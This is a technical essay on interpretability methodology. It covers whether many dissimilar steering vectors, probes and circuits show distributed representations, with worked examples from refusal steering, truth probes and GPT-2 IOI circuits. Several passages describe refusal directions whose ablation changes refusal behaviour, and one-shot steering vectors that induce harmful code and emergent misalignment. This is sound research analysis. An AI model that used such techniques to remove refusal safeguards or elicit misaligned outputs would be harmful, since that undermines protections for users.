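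Agreement between vectors' effects is more informative many layers before the output than at the very end. Vectors that make the model choose the same next token must share some effect on the logits, so agreement at the end partly follows from the success test. The researcher should therefore measure agreement at several layers and compare it with the agreement found for random vectors of the same length and for vectors that produce a different behaviour.

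If the later changes have rank 1, the network could have either a bottleneck or redundant copies. In the toy model with two spare copies, pushing either copy raises the same score $s$, so the later changes are identical, just as they are with a bottleneck.

### The code vectors at layer 16

One reader of the write-up on the code vectors asked the model how to feed a cat, added each of the 1,558 vectors at layer 8, and compared the resulting activations at layer 16 with those produced by the first vector. The cosine similarities were high for most vectors and lower for the last ones, which often fail to produce code. Random vectors produced activations that had low similarity to one another.

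The reader compared whole activations instead of changes in activations, which can exaggerate similarity. But this would have affected the random vectors too, so it is unlikely to explain the result.

A bigger limitation is that the search trained the vectors to agree at layer 16, so agreement there on the training prompt only shows that the search worked. Agreement on new prompts is stronger evidence, because the search could have found vectors that match on one prompt and diverge on others, like those in the three-dimensional example. The search probably didn't use the question about the cat, but that is only one prompt. A fuller test would use many prompts and include layers between 8 and 16, where the search did not directly require agreement.

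MELBO, the source of the first code vector, avoids this problem because it does not train its vectors to match one another. Two of its orthogonal vectors both changed whether a model refused a request. The changes they caused later in the network had a cosine similarity of 0.52 over all tokens and 0.87 at the marker that opens the model's reply. The right baseline for these figures is 0.25 rather than zero, because 0.25 was the average over all pairs of vectors in that experiment, including pairs with different effects on behaviour.

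### Whether different refusal vectors use the same connections

*What Drives Representation Steering* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compares which parts of a model different steering vectors act through. The researchers obtained refusal vectors in three ways: from the difference between average activations, by training on example responses, and by training on preferences between responses. The vectors had pairwise cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, the researchers looked for a circuit in the layers after the steering point that reproduced at least 85% of its effect on the logits, and found that about 10% of the connections were enough.

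Cheng and colleagues found that the circuits for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more in both models they compared, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They divide the number of shared connections by the size of the smaller circuit. This gives higher figures than dividing by the number of connections that appear in at least one of the two circuits, which would turn a 90% overlap between circuits of equal size into 82%. But two random circuits that each contained 10% of the connections would overlap by only about 10% by their measure. A circuit found for one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large reproduced less than 10%.

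This is good evidence that dissimilar vectors can act through shared connections. The circuit for a vector that steers something other than refusal would be a stronger control than random circuits, because some connections may matter for almost any change in the output. Two vectors could also produce different signals in the same connections, which the rank test would reveal.

Cheng and colleagues also found that zeroing a random 40% of a vector's entries left most of its effect. They suggest that the vector carries the refusal signal redundantly across many dimensions, but a single direction would give the same result. The effect $Jv$ is a sum over the vector's entries, so removing a random 40% of them leaves about 60% of the sum on average. If that is enough to pass the success test, the vector still works even if no entry duplicates another.

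The eleven refusal directions found by Joad and colleagues have similar effects, but this is weaker evidence of a shared route because steering at the reported strengths could hide differences between them. In Gemma 2 9B, every direction made the model refuse 92% to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93% to 100% of harmless ones, as almost any sufficiently strong push towards refusal would. One direction in Qwen-7B-Chat had hardly any effect, with refusal rates of 50% and 47% compared with 50% before steering. Joad and colleagues do report similar trade-offs at lower strengths, though some directions approached the maximum more gradually.

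The wording of the refusals also differed. Some directions produced short expressions of confusion, and others produced legal or moral objections. The vectors must therefore differ in some of their later effects, which a test that checks only whether the model refuses could miss. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features, and found a small set of features common to the different kinds of refusal and a larger set specific to one or a few kinds.

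### One dimension can allow many directions

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls it. This is different from the number of directions that work. In the three-dimensional example, one dimension is enough to control the score, but infinitely many directions would each work.

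They found that one dimension was enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and that directions computed in different ways gave similar control. They interpret this as evidence that several distinct directions work. However, two of their methods probably give nearly the same direction. One takes the average difference between activations on the two kinds of prompt. The other takes the direction along which those differences are largest overall, which is usually close to the average. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only these two methods worked well. The evidence is better for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where a third method, which subtracts the average difference first, also worked.

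Even five dimensions did not reliably control refusals that the model gave because it was instructed to refuse everything. Wang, Miehling and colleagues conclude that this kind of refusal has a richer geometry. But they extracted its directions differently. For safety refusals, they compared activations on harmful and harmless prompts, before any response. For instructed refusals, they compared activations at the end of complete responses that either refused or complied, which may find directions that result from a refusal instead of ones that cause it. Five other dimensions might still control instructed refusals.

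Comparisons at a single layer can also mislead when the vectors act at many layers. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained vectors to reproduce the effect of a written instruction on the model's activations. Different methods that added a vector at every layer learned vectors with low similarity to one another, even at layers where the resulting activations closely matched those produced by the instruction. A method can make more of the change at early layers and less at later ones, or the reverse, so its vector at one layer depends on what it has already added. The accumulated change in the activations is therefore a better basis for comparison.

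### Orthogonal directions that affect each other

Later layers can connect two directions that are orthogonal at an earlier layer. A common reason for treating such directions as separate mechanisms is that removing one leaves an activation's component along the other unchanged, but this is guaranteed only at the layer where the researcher removes it.

Suppose an activation is (2, 1, 10), and the next layer adds half of the first number to the second, giving (2, 2, 10). The cosine similarity with the second axis is then 0.19. If a researcher sets the first number to zero before this layer, the layer outputs (0, 1, 10), and the cosine similarity falls to 0.10. Ablating the first axis roughly halves the activation's later cosine similarity with the second, even though the two axes are orthogonal.

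Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found this effect in Gemma 2 2B. They trained a refusal direction to be orthogonal to the usual one, which comes from the difference between average activations. Ablating either direction reduced how strongly later activations expressed the other. They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $l$ in a chosen set,

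$$\cos\left(x^{(l)}, \lambda\right) = \cos\left(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\left(x^{(l)}, \mu\right) = \cos\left(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\right)$$

where $x^{(l)}$ is the normal activation and the subscript marks the activation when the researcher ablates the other direction.

Strictly, the definition can fail even if the directions do not interact, because removing one direction from the activation shortens it, which raises its cosine with the other direction. The rise is only 0.5% if the activation's cosine with the removed direction is 0.1, but 15% if that cosine is 0.5. In practice, the researchers reduce the differences in cosine during training and do not require them to be zero.

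With this added constraint, Wollschläger and colleagues still found several directions that affected refusal more than random directions did, though the directions found later had weaker effects. Ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one. They conclude that distinct mechanisms govern refusal.

The results support separate contributions, but those contributions could still act through the same later direction. In the toy model where later layers receive $s = (a+b)/2$, changing $a$ does not affect $b$, and changing $b$ does not affect $a$, so the two are representationally independent by the definition, apart from the small effect of length. Removing both also lowers $s$ more than removing one. But both act only through $s$, and the definition does not test for this because it only checks whether the two directions affect each other. A researcher could test for it by stacking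 the later changes that the directions cause into a matrix and finding its rank.

Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they trained all the directions towards the same target responses, which may limit how distinct the resulting mechanisms can be. As with the code vectors, this kind of search favours directions whose effects are similar near the output. They also found sets of up to five orthogonal directions whose mixtures affected refusal, as long as no direction had a negative weight. They call such a set of mixtures a concept cone. All the mixtures they tested had length 1, so they resemble the rescaled averages of the code vectors, which worked, rather than the plain averages, which failed.

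### Vectors trained on single examples

When vectors trained on different targets have similar effects, the similarity is more informative because training did not require it. Dunefsky, in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, trained four vectors in Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, each to make the model write a different piece of harmful code on one prompt. All four also made the model more likely to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Researchers call this spread from a narrow harmful behaviour to general ones emergent misalignment.

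The four vectors had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.217 and 0.374, with a median of 0.272. These values are low for vectors with a similar effect, but well above the cosine of about 0.014 that is typical for two random directions in the model's 5,120 dimensions. A single shared direction could explain the similarities. If each vector had a cosine of 0.52 with that direction, and the parts of the vectors outside it were orthogonal to each other, every pairwise cosine would be 0.27.

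Dunefsky also trained a fifth vector to produce a violent answer to an ordinary question. Its median cosine with the other four was 0.095, which would result from a cosine of 0.18 with the same shared direction. But Dunefsky read only a few of its outputs, so they are weak evidence that a nearly orthogonal vector has the same general effect.

Dunefsky added a second vector, which discouraged refusals, alongside each of the four harmful-code vectors. Sharing this vector could have made their effects look more alike, although it caused much less misalignment by itself. The average of the four harmful-code vectors still seemed to produce misaligned answers, judging by a quick look at some samples. Dunefsky did not compare the changes that the vectors cause later in the network, so it is unclear whether they converge on one internal direction or only produce similar answers.

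Dunefsky also found that one vector's effects changed with its strength. Words related to general misalignment were most common at lower strengths, and words related to hacking, the vector's original target, were most common at higher ones. If the other vectors behave similarly, the changes they cause later in the network could have a rank near 1 at moderate strengths and a higher rank at large ones. A test at only one strength could therefore find either a shared effect or several separate ones in the same set of vectors, depending on the strength chosen.

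## Why many different probes can read one property

Many dissimilar probes suggest much the same conclusion as many dissimilar steering vectors. If 50 orthogonal probes can each detect whether a word leans male or female, gender seems to take up 50 dimensions.

### Removing one probe's direction and training another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a common way to find such probes, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Their aim was to remove a property from a set of vectors so that no linear classifier could predict it:

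1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Remove each vector's component along the direction the classifier reads.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left.
4. Repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

"Null It Out" tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, using thousands of words that lean male or female. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its accuracy was 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. The paper used 300 rounds for biographies encoded by BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, and concluded that the gender subspace consists of "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

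Ravfogel and colleagues labelled each word by the component of its GloVe vector along one direction, the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Many orthogonal probes could predict this property, even though it was defined by a single direction. This is a reason to doubt that a property has many dimensions just because many orthogonal probes can predict it.

### A second probe that works because of correlated noise

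For example, suppose each activation is $(x, y)$, and two equally common classes have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each class, $x$ and $y$ are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9.

The value of $y$ has the same distribution in both classes, so by itself it is useless for telling them apart. But it is a good guide to the noise in $x$, and the best linear probe uses it to cancel most of that noise. This probe computes $x - 0.9y$, which averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other. Its variance is

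$$1 - 2(0.9)(0.9) + 0.9^2 = 0.19$$

so its standard deviation is 0.44. Each class mean is 2.29 standard deviations from the midpoint, which gives an accuracy of 98.9%.

INLP now removes the direction (1, −0.9). The only direction left is (0.9, 1), and a probe along it computes $0.9x + y$. The probe's output has class averages of 0.9 and −0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.85, so each average is 0.49 standard deviations from the midpoint.

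| Direction removed | Best remaining probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −0.9) | 98.9% |
| The first probe's, (1, −0.9) | (0.9, 1) | 68.7% |
| The difference between the class means, (1, 0) | None | 50% |

The second probe succeeds because the first probe's direction pointed partly towards the noise. That direction is 42 degrees away from the difference between the class means, so removing it leaves part of the difference behind. Real probes also pick up other features. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a trained probe that gave weight to something other than the concept, even in a setup designed to favour learning only the concept.

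If the noise were uncorrelated, the best probe would be (1, 0), with an accuracy of 84.1%, and INLP would stop after one round. A change of coordinates would also stop it after one round. If we replace $x$ with $x' = x - 0.9y$ and keep $y$, the noise in the two coordinates is uncorrelated. The best probe then reads only $x'$, and removing $x'$ leaves an accuracy of 50%. The number of successful probes falls from two to one, although no information is lost.

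Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove a similar result. They criticise a study of video models that counted tens of orthogonal probes and concluded that the models represent physical variables in a distributed way. In their simulations, iterative erasure stopped after one removal in all 20 runs with the original coordinates, but made at least two in every run after they mixed the coordinates without losing information. The count is meaningful only relative to a chosen way of measuring lengths and angles, which researchers should fix in advance.

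### Why one direction is enough to erase a two-class property

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that linear probes can learn nothing about a property exactly when all its classes have the same mean activation. The theorem covers probes trained with convex losses, which include the usual ones. A loss is convex if the average loss over several scores is never lower than the loss at their average. Half of the proof takes three steps:

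1. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean.
2. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss on a class is at least what it would be if every member received that average score.
3. If all the class means are equal, every class has the same average score, so the probe cannot beat a constant guess.

Conversely, if the class means differ, a probe that uses the difference slightly will have a lower loss than a constant guess. To erase a two-class property, a researcher therefore only has to remove one direction, the difference between the two class means.

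For a two-class property, INLP can finish only when the span of the directions it has removed contains the difference between the class means. In the example, the first probe covers 55% of that difference's squared length, and the second covers the other 45%. In a long series of probes, each can cover a small part, subject to the same bound that limits orthogonal steering vectors.

LEACE, the erasure method in the paper, also tries to change the activations as little as possible. For two classes, it replaces an activation $h$ with

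$$h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\,\delta$$

where $w$ is the best least-squares probe, $\mu$ is the overall mean and $\delta$ is the difference between the class means. The probe determines how far to move the activation, but the movement is along $\delta$. In the example, this turns $(x, y)$ into $(0.9y, y)$. The average squared change is 1.19, compared with 2 for setting $x$ to zero, and a probe's accuracy is 50% either way.

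In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022), some of the researchers who developed INLP revised their earlier view. Their method, R-LACE, searches for the direction whose removal most worsens the performance of the best remaining probe. They used it to remove gender from BERT's encodings of biographies, then tested how well classifiers could predict gender and profession.

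| Removed from BERT's encodings | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| One direction, R-LACE | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| One direction, INLP | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| 100 directions, INLP | 53.2% | 71.9% |

Removing one well-chosen direction was enough to bring gender prediction down to about 53.5%, the score from always guessing the more common gender. Removing 100 directions with INLP also removed information about professions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) similarly found that a single projection, which removed the difference between the mean representations of the two genders, hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

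### What the theorem does not rule out

For any two-class property, there is a single direction whose removal from a network's activations stops all linear probes from detecting the property. This is true of any network, even one with random weights, so finding such a direction is no evidence that the network stores the property in one place.

Nonlinear probes can often still read the property after linear erasure. After 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe, a small neural network predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy, and after R-LACE, nonlinear classifiers scored above 90%. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use the remaining information.

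Even a linear score can help tell two classes apart when their means are equal. Suppose one class scores −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the rest, while the other scores 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest. Both means are 0, but guessing the class from the sign is right 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks members of one class above members of the other.

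Erasing a property with more than two classes can require removing more than one direction. The means of $V$ classes differ from their overall average along at most $V - 1$ directions. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) applies this limit to concepts in arithmetic. For 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's activations, while INLP removed 360 and still did not fully erase the tags. The limit of 17 would be higher under a labelling scheme with more tags.

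### Information that really is spread across neurons

Suppose each of 2,000 neurons averages 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with independent noise of variance 1. If a probe sums $k$ of these neurons, each class mean is $0.1\sqrt{k}$ standard deviations from the midpoint. A probe on one neuron is 54% accurate, a probe on 400 is 97.7% accurate, and a probe on all 2,000 is more than 99.99% accurate. The neurons can be split into five groups of 400, so five probes that share no neurons can each read the property with 97.7% accuracy.

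INLP would stop after one round here, because the noise is uncorrelated and the best probe lies along the difference between the means. It therefore counts one direction for a property spread over 2,000 neurons, and two for the earlier example, where only $x$ differs between the classes. Training probes on different subsets of neurons, instead of on orthogonal directions, is a better way to test whether information is spread across neurons.

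In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Vedant Nanda, Till Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained probes on random subsets of neurons in image classifiers. When the task was to sort images into ten classes, a probe on a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet50's second-to-last layer came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe on the whole layer. Different random subsets gave very similar results, so the information was not concentrated in a few neurons.

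The size of the subset needed depended on the task and the layer. To keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy, the probe needed 10% of the neurons on the ten-class task, but 80% on a task with 102 kinds of flower. When the researchers trained a version of the network with only eight neurons in that layer, the probe needed almost all of them.

Large subsets of neurons performed about as well as the same number of principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most. This suggests that the main directions of variation each involve many neurons. Dropping neurons reduced accuracy mostly on a few classes, so the subsets do not carry everything the full layer does. As in the example with 2,000 neurons, information can be spread across single neurons and still be repeated across large groups of them. But Nanda and colleagues trained a new probe for each subset, so their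 results do not show that the network's own next layer could work with only 20% of its inputs.

### Repeated searches for a truth direction

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a probe for truth without using labels. It takes pairs of contradictory statements and trains a probe to give them probabilities $p$ and $q$ that minimise

$$(p + q - 1)^2 + \min(p, q)^2$$

The first term favours probabilities that add up to 1, and the second favours confident answers.

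One researcher ran CCS 20 times on the same activations, requiring each new probe to be orthogonal to the earlier ones. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 92% with the first probe to 91% with the second, and was only slightly lower after 20 rounds. Removing the difference between the mean activations on true and false statements reduced the accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels to about 50%. The 20 probes therefore do not show that truth occupies 20 separate dimensions, although the researcher at first described them as many truth-like features.

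Random probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. This is partly because CCS does not identify which of its two groups is the true one, so the evaluation reverses the answers of any probe that scores below 50%. The accuracy of random probes is therefore a better baseline here than 50%.

It also helps to check whether the probes make the same mistakes. Two probes that are each right 90% of the time on a balanced set will agree on about 82% of the examples if their errors are independent, and on all of them if they are wrong on the same examples. High agreement suggests the probes are reading the same information. Low agreement is harder to interpret, because it can come from independent noise as well as from reading different information.

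### When truth needs more than one dimension

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, describes a 2024 finding by Bürger and colleagues that models represent truth in a subspace of several dimensions. A truth direction can work for both affirmative and negated statements even though other directions also matter. Suppose a model represents statements like this:

| | True | False |
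|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Negated | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

The first number indicates truth for every statement. The class means over the whole dataset are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so removing the first number erases truth for linear probes. But a probe trained only on affirmative statements can still read truth perfectly from the second number. Researchers should therefore repeat the erasure test within meaningful groups. If the property is still readable there, and the difference between the class means points in a different direction in each group, that is much better evidence of several dimensions than a long series of orthogonal probes.

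*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the directions for "is true" and "is false" are not opposites in 16 models, and concludes that they span a low-dimensional subspace. But the paper allows for statements that are neither true nor false. If the means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, the directions that separate each class from the other two have cosine similarities of −0.5, whereas opposite directions would have −1. The result supports more than one dimension, but the second dimension may distinguish statements that are either true or false from those that are neither.

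In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report that truth directions depend on the layer, the type and difficulty of the task, and the instructions in the prompt. Correlated noise could explain some failures of a probe to transfer. Suppose a second dataset has the same class means as the two-dimensional example, but a noise covariance of −0.9. Its best probe is (1, 0.9), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the first dataset's probe, (1, −0.9). The first dataset's probe scores 98.9% on its own data and 70.5% on the second dataset, although the difference between the class means is the same in both. Correlated noise does not as easily explain why truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks.

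A single direction that works well is not strong evidence against an encoding across several dimensions. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) found that one direction could distinguish reasoning tasks from factual recall as accurately as a probe on all 1,024 dimensions. The paper treats this as evidence against an encoding across several directions, though only for the 400 examples it studied. But a linear probe for two classes also reads a single direction, even if that direction combines several features. The equal accuracy therefore shows that fitting the direction freely in all 1,024 dimensions did not improve the probe.

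Estimates of a subspace's size also depend on the cut-off. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) found that it took 61 to 74 dimensions to capture 98% of the squared size of the signal it studied. The paper warns that this does not imply a single true rank, because the count depends on the method and the 98% threshold.

### Readable information that the model may not use

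Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes can read. They removed each property from its activations with INLP and measured how well the model still predicted words. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. But removing 36 directions for this property barely changed word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing the property affected word prediction.

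BERT may still use phrase boundaries despite this result. Elazar and colleagues suggest that it may use them in earlier layers, and the removal could also have left a nonlinear signal intact.

When removal does harm the model, the cause may be the number of directions removed. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the study with methods that remove fewer directions. BERT originally predicted 94.1% of words correctly. The table shows its accuracy after they removed information about detailed part-of-speech tags.

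| Method | Projections | Accuracy | Accuracy after as many random projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

Removing the tags with INLP did less damage than removing random directions, so that experiment provides no evidence that BERT uses the tags. The experiments with the other two methods do, because removing random directions had almost no effect in them. The method can also change the layer where a property seems to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

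Removing a property from one layer may also have little effect because later layers can recompute it. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE to the input of every layer in several language models. In LLaMA 7B, removing part-of-speech information raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that does not adjust for correlations between features raised the error to 3.24. Since both methods target the same linear information, much of the difference probably comes from damage to other features.

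## Judging circuits that barely overlap

A probe only has to read information from a network, but a circuit has to perform the task while the rest of the network is ablated. Two working circuits that share almost nothing are therefore better evidence that a representation is distributed than two dissimilar probes are. They are still weak evidence if many such circuits would exist anyway, or if a circuit can pass the test without doing what the full model does.

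### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could test every possible circuit. One of them has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes the XOR of two inputs. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started from two algorithms for XOR, looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' steps, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

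Many of these explanations may not be real alternatives to each other. The researchers did not require the circuits to be minimal, so adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. With seven harmless connections, each of which can be included or left out, one circuit becomes 128.

Different interpretations can also describe the same computation. Suppose a neuron's activation is the average of two binary inputs, so it is 0, 0.5 or 1. Applying a cut-off of 0.25 to this activation gives OR, and a cut-off of 0.75 gives AND. The next layer may use both to compute XOR, which is true when OR is true and AND is false.

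The median number of circuit interpretations grew quickly with network size, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had only one. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, so a model that uses the same neurons for many tasks may allow fewer interpretations of each. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

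They point out that having several explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. It matters to someone who wants to know how the network represents something, because the explanations then conflict.

### Twenty circuits for one task in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, make a much more ambitious case with GPT-2 small. Their search gives each connection $e$ a number $p_e$ between 0 and 1 that measures how likely the search is to keep the connection. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to find a circuit that performs the task alone, has few connections, and breaks the task when removed from the full model. After finding one circuit, $R$, the researchers search again with an added penalty:

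$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{e \in R} p_e$$

Here $M$ is the number of connections in the model. The penalty grows when the new search keeps connections from $R$, which pushes the search towards a different circuit.

This method produced the two circuits for the IOI task that overlap by 4.1%. Each uses just under 4% of the model's connections and outputs the right name every time. On eight other benchmarks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

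The researchers then found 20 circuits for the IOI task, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Together the circuits use 7,382 connections, but only 11 appear in all of them. Searching within these 11, they found a circuit of three connections that is 86.7% accurate. Even these three do not seem essential, since removing any one of them from the full model has almost no effect.

Other search methods also gave unstable results. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, produced different circuits when the researchers changed only the order in which it examined each layer's attention heads.

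Chen and colleagues conclude that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. Their explanation, the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis, is that so many circuits are possible that many with little overlap must have the same effect. Suppose four connections add 5, 4, 2 and 1 to the score of the right answer. A circuit made of the first and last connections adds 6, and so does a circuit made of the middle two, though they share no connections.

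### How low an overlap of 4.1% is

Two random circuits that each contain a small share of a model's connections will barely overlap, so the overlap between two real circuits should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections in this analysis, and the two IOI circuits contain 1,158 and 1,289 of them. Random circuits of those sizes would share about 46 connections, while the IOI circuits share 96.

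| What the two IOI circuits share | Measured overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Connections, with the penalty | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| Connections, without the penalty | 18.5% | about 1.5% |
| Components, with the penalty | 64.2% | 54% |

Without the penalty, the overlap is about twelve times what chance would produce. The search therefore clearly favors certain connections, and much of the dissimilarity comes from the penalty, which steers it away from them. The penalty doesn't invalidate the low-overlap circuits, but it means the 4.1% figure shows how different two circuits can be rather than how different they usually are.

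The circuits share many components mainly because each one includes about 70% of the model's attention heads and MLPs. They differ much more in their connections than in their components.

The 20 circuits share a small core that can do most of the task. Only 11 of the 7,382 connections that appear in at least one circuit appear in all 20, but those 11 are more than 90% accurate on their own. Twenty random circuits of the same size would almost certainly have no connection in common.

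Counting only the connections that appear in every circuit also exaggerates the differences. If each search independently had a 90% chance of keeping a useful connection, that connection would appear in all 20 circuits only 12% of the time. The number of connections that appear in most of the circuits is a better measure of what they have in common.

### Whether the two circuits can work independently

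Removing the first IOI circuit from the full model reduces accuracy to 46.2%, about chance for a choice between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remain. Removing the second circuit has nearly the same effect. These results suggest that the circuits are not spare copies of each other, because the model should still perform the task after losing a spare copy.

Each circuit is therefore both a sufficient set and a blocking set. In a monotone system, every sufficient set overlaps every blocking set, so the two circuits must share at least one connection. The 96 connections they share may include some that both circuits need. Alternatively, the system may not be monotone, and when one circuit is removed, connections outside both may interfere with the other.

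Either way, the result is evidence against two fully independent mechanisms. It is less decisive than it looks because the search rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the task, so the search may have added connections that the model needs for other reasons.

### Matching the whole output instead of one answer

A circuit passes the IOI test if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. It can pass while giving both names almost no probability and predicting some other word. A stricter test compares the circuit's probabilities for every possible next token with the full model's.

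Chen and colleagues tried both targets with another search method, Edge Pruning, and got very different overlaps on the IOI task.

| Training target | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Connections in every circuit | Average size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right name | 6.4% | 35 | 320 | 98.65% |
| The full output distribution | 34.0% | 226 | 499 | 96.95% |

On a task of completing Python documentation, the lowest overlap rose from 10.9% to 34.4%. Larger circuits overlap more by chance, but the overlap expected by chance is less than 1% for the IOI circuits in both rows of the table.

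Chen and colleagues argue that the stricter target makes the search look more stable than it is, because it adds connections that shape the rest of the output but are unrelated to the task. This is probably part of the explanation, but a looser target also accepts more degenerate solutions, which can differ from one another in ways unrelated to how the model performs the task. Testing whether the additional shared connections affect the choice between the two names would help separate these explanations.

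Even with the stricter target, the two least similar circuits share only about a third of their connections. The success test explains much of the difference but does not identify a unique circuit.

### The three connections

The three-connection circuit runs from the input to the MLP in layer 0, then to the value input of attention head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), and from there to the output. Removing these connections from the full model gives this result:

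| Core connections removed | Accuracy of the full model |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Any two of the three connections form a blocking set, which is small for a model with about 32,500 connections. If the system is monotone, every sufficient circuit must contain at least one connection from each pair, and so at least two of the three. Any two sufficient circuits then share at least one of these connections, even though, as Chen and colleagues emphasise, no single connection is indispensable.

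Other results also suggest that the circuits depend on this core. All 20 circuits contain the three connections, and removing them reduces the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%. When the researchers excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit that performed the full task with more than 80% accuracy. These results make it unlikely that the circuits are 20 separate mechanisms.

The pattern in the table is also strange for a chain. Cutting one link should stop everything that travels along the whole chain, so cutting a second link should do no further damage by that route. The first connection also feeds many other components through the MLP, but this does not explain why removing only the last two connections is so harmful. This result needs replication before anyone treats it as evidence of redundancy.

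Chen and colleagues did find circuits without any of the three connections after they split the task into two sentence types. In one type, the right answer is always the first name, and in the other it is always the second. A circuit for a single type could therefore pass by always choosing the same position, without detecting which name occurs twice. Testing each circuit on the other sentence type would show whether it relies on position.

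### A possible shortcut through head 10.7

Head 10.7 is a surprising component to find at the centre of a successful IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues found that some heads, which they call negative name movers, work against the name movers and make the model less confident in its answer. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), which compares its own IOI circuit with theirs, identifies head 10.7 as one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

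Negative name mover heads lower the score of whatever they attend to, as *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) explains. In the full model, these heads attend to all the names, so they lower the score of the right answer too.

The three-connection circuit may pass the test because of this. An attention head compares the current token's query with earlier tokens' keys to determine where to attend, then copies information from those tokens' values. The circuit supplies head 10.7 with values but not queries or keys. The researchers replaced all missing inputs with zeros, so the queries and keys should be the same at every position, and the head should attend equally to every token so far.

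Suppose the prompt has 15 tokens and mentions Brian twice and Justin once. The head gives 2/15 of its attention to "Brian" and 1/15 to "Justin". If full attention to a name would lower its logit by 30, Brian's logit falls by 4 and Justin's by 2. Justin, the right answer, now has the higher logit. The circuit has only penalised the more frequent name more heavily, without using any information about who gives something to whom.

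This explanation is an inference from the circuit's connections and the head's usual behaviour, not a published result. It assumes that the head still lowers the scores of names when its values come only from the layer 0 MLP. The circuit could be imperfectly accurate because the head suppresses some names more than others.

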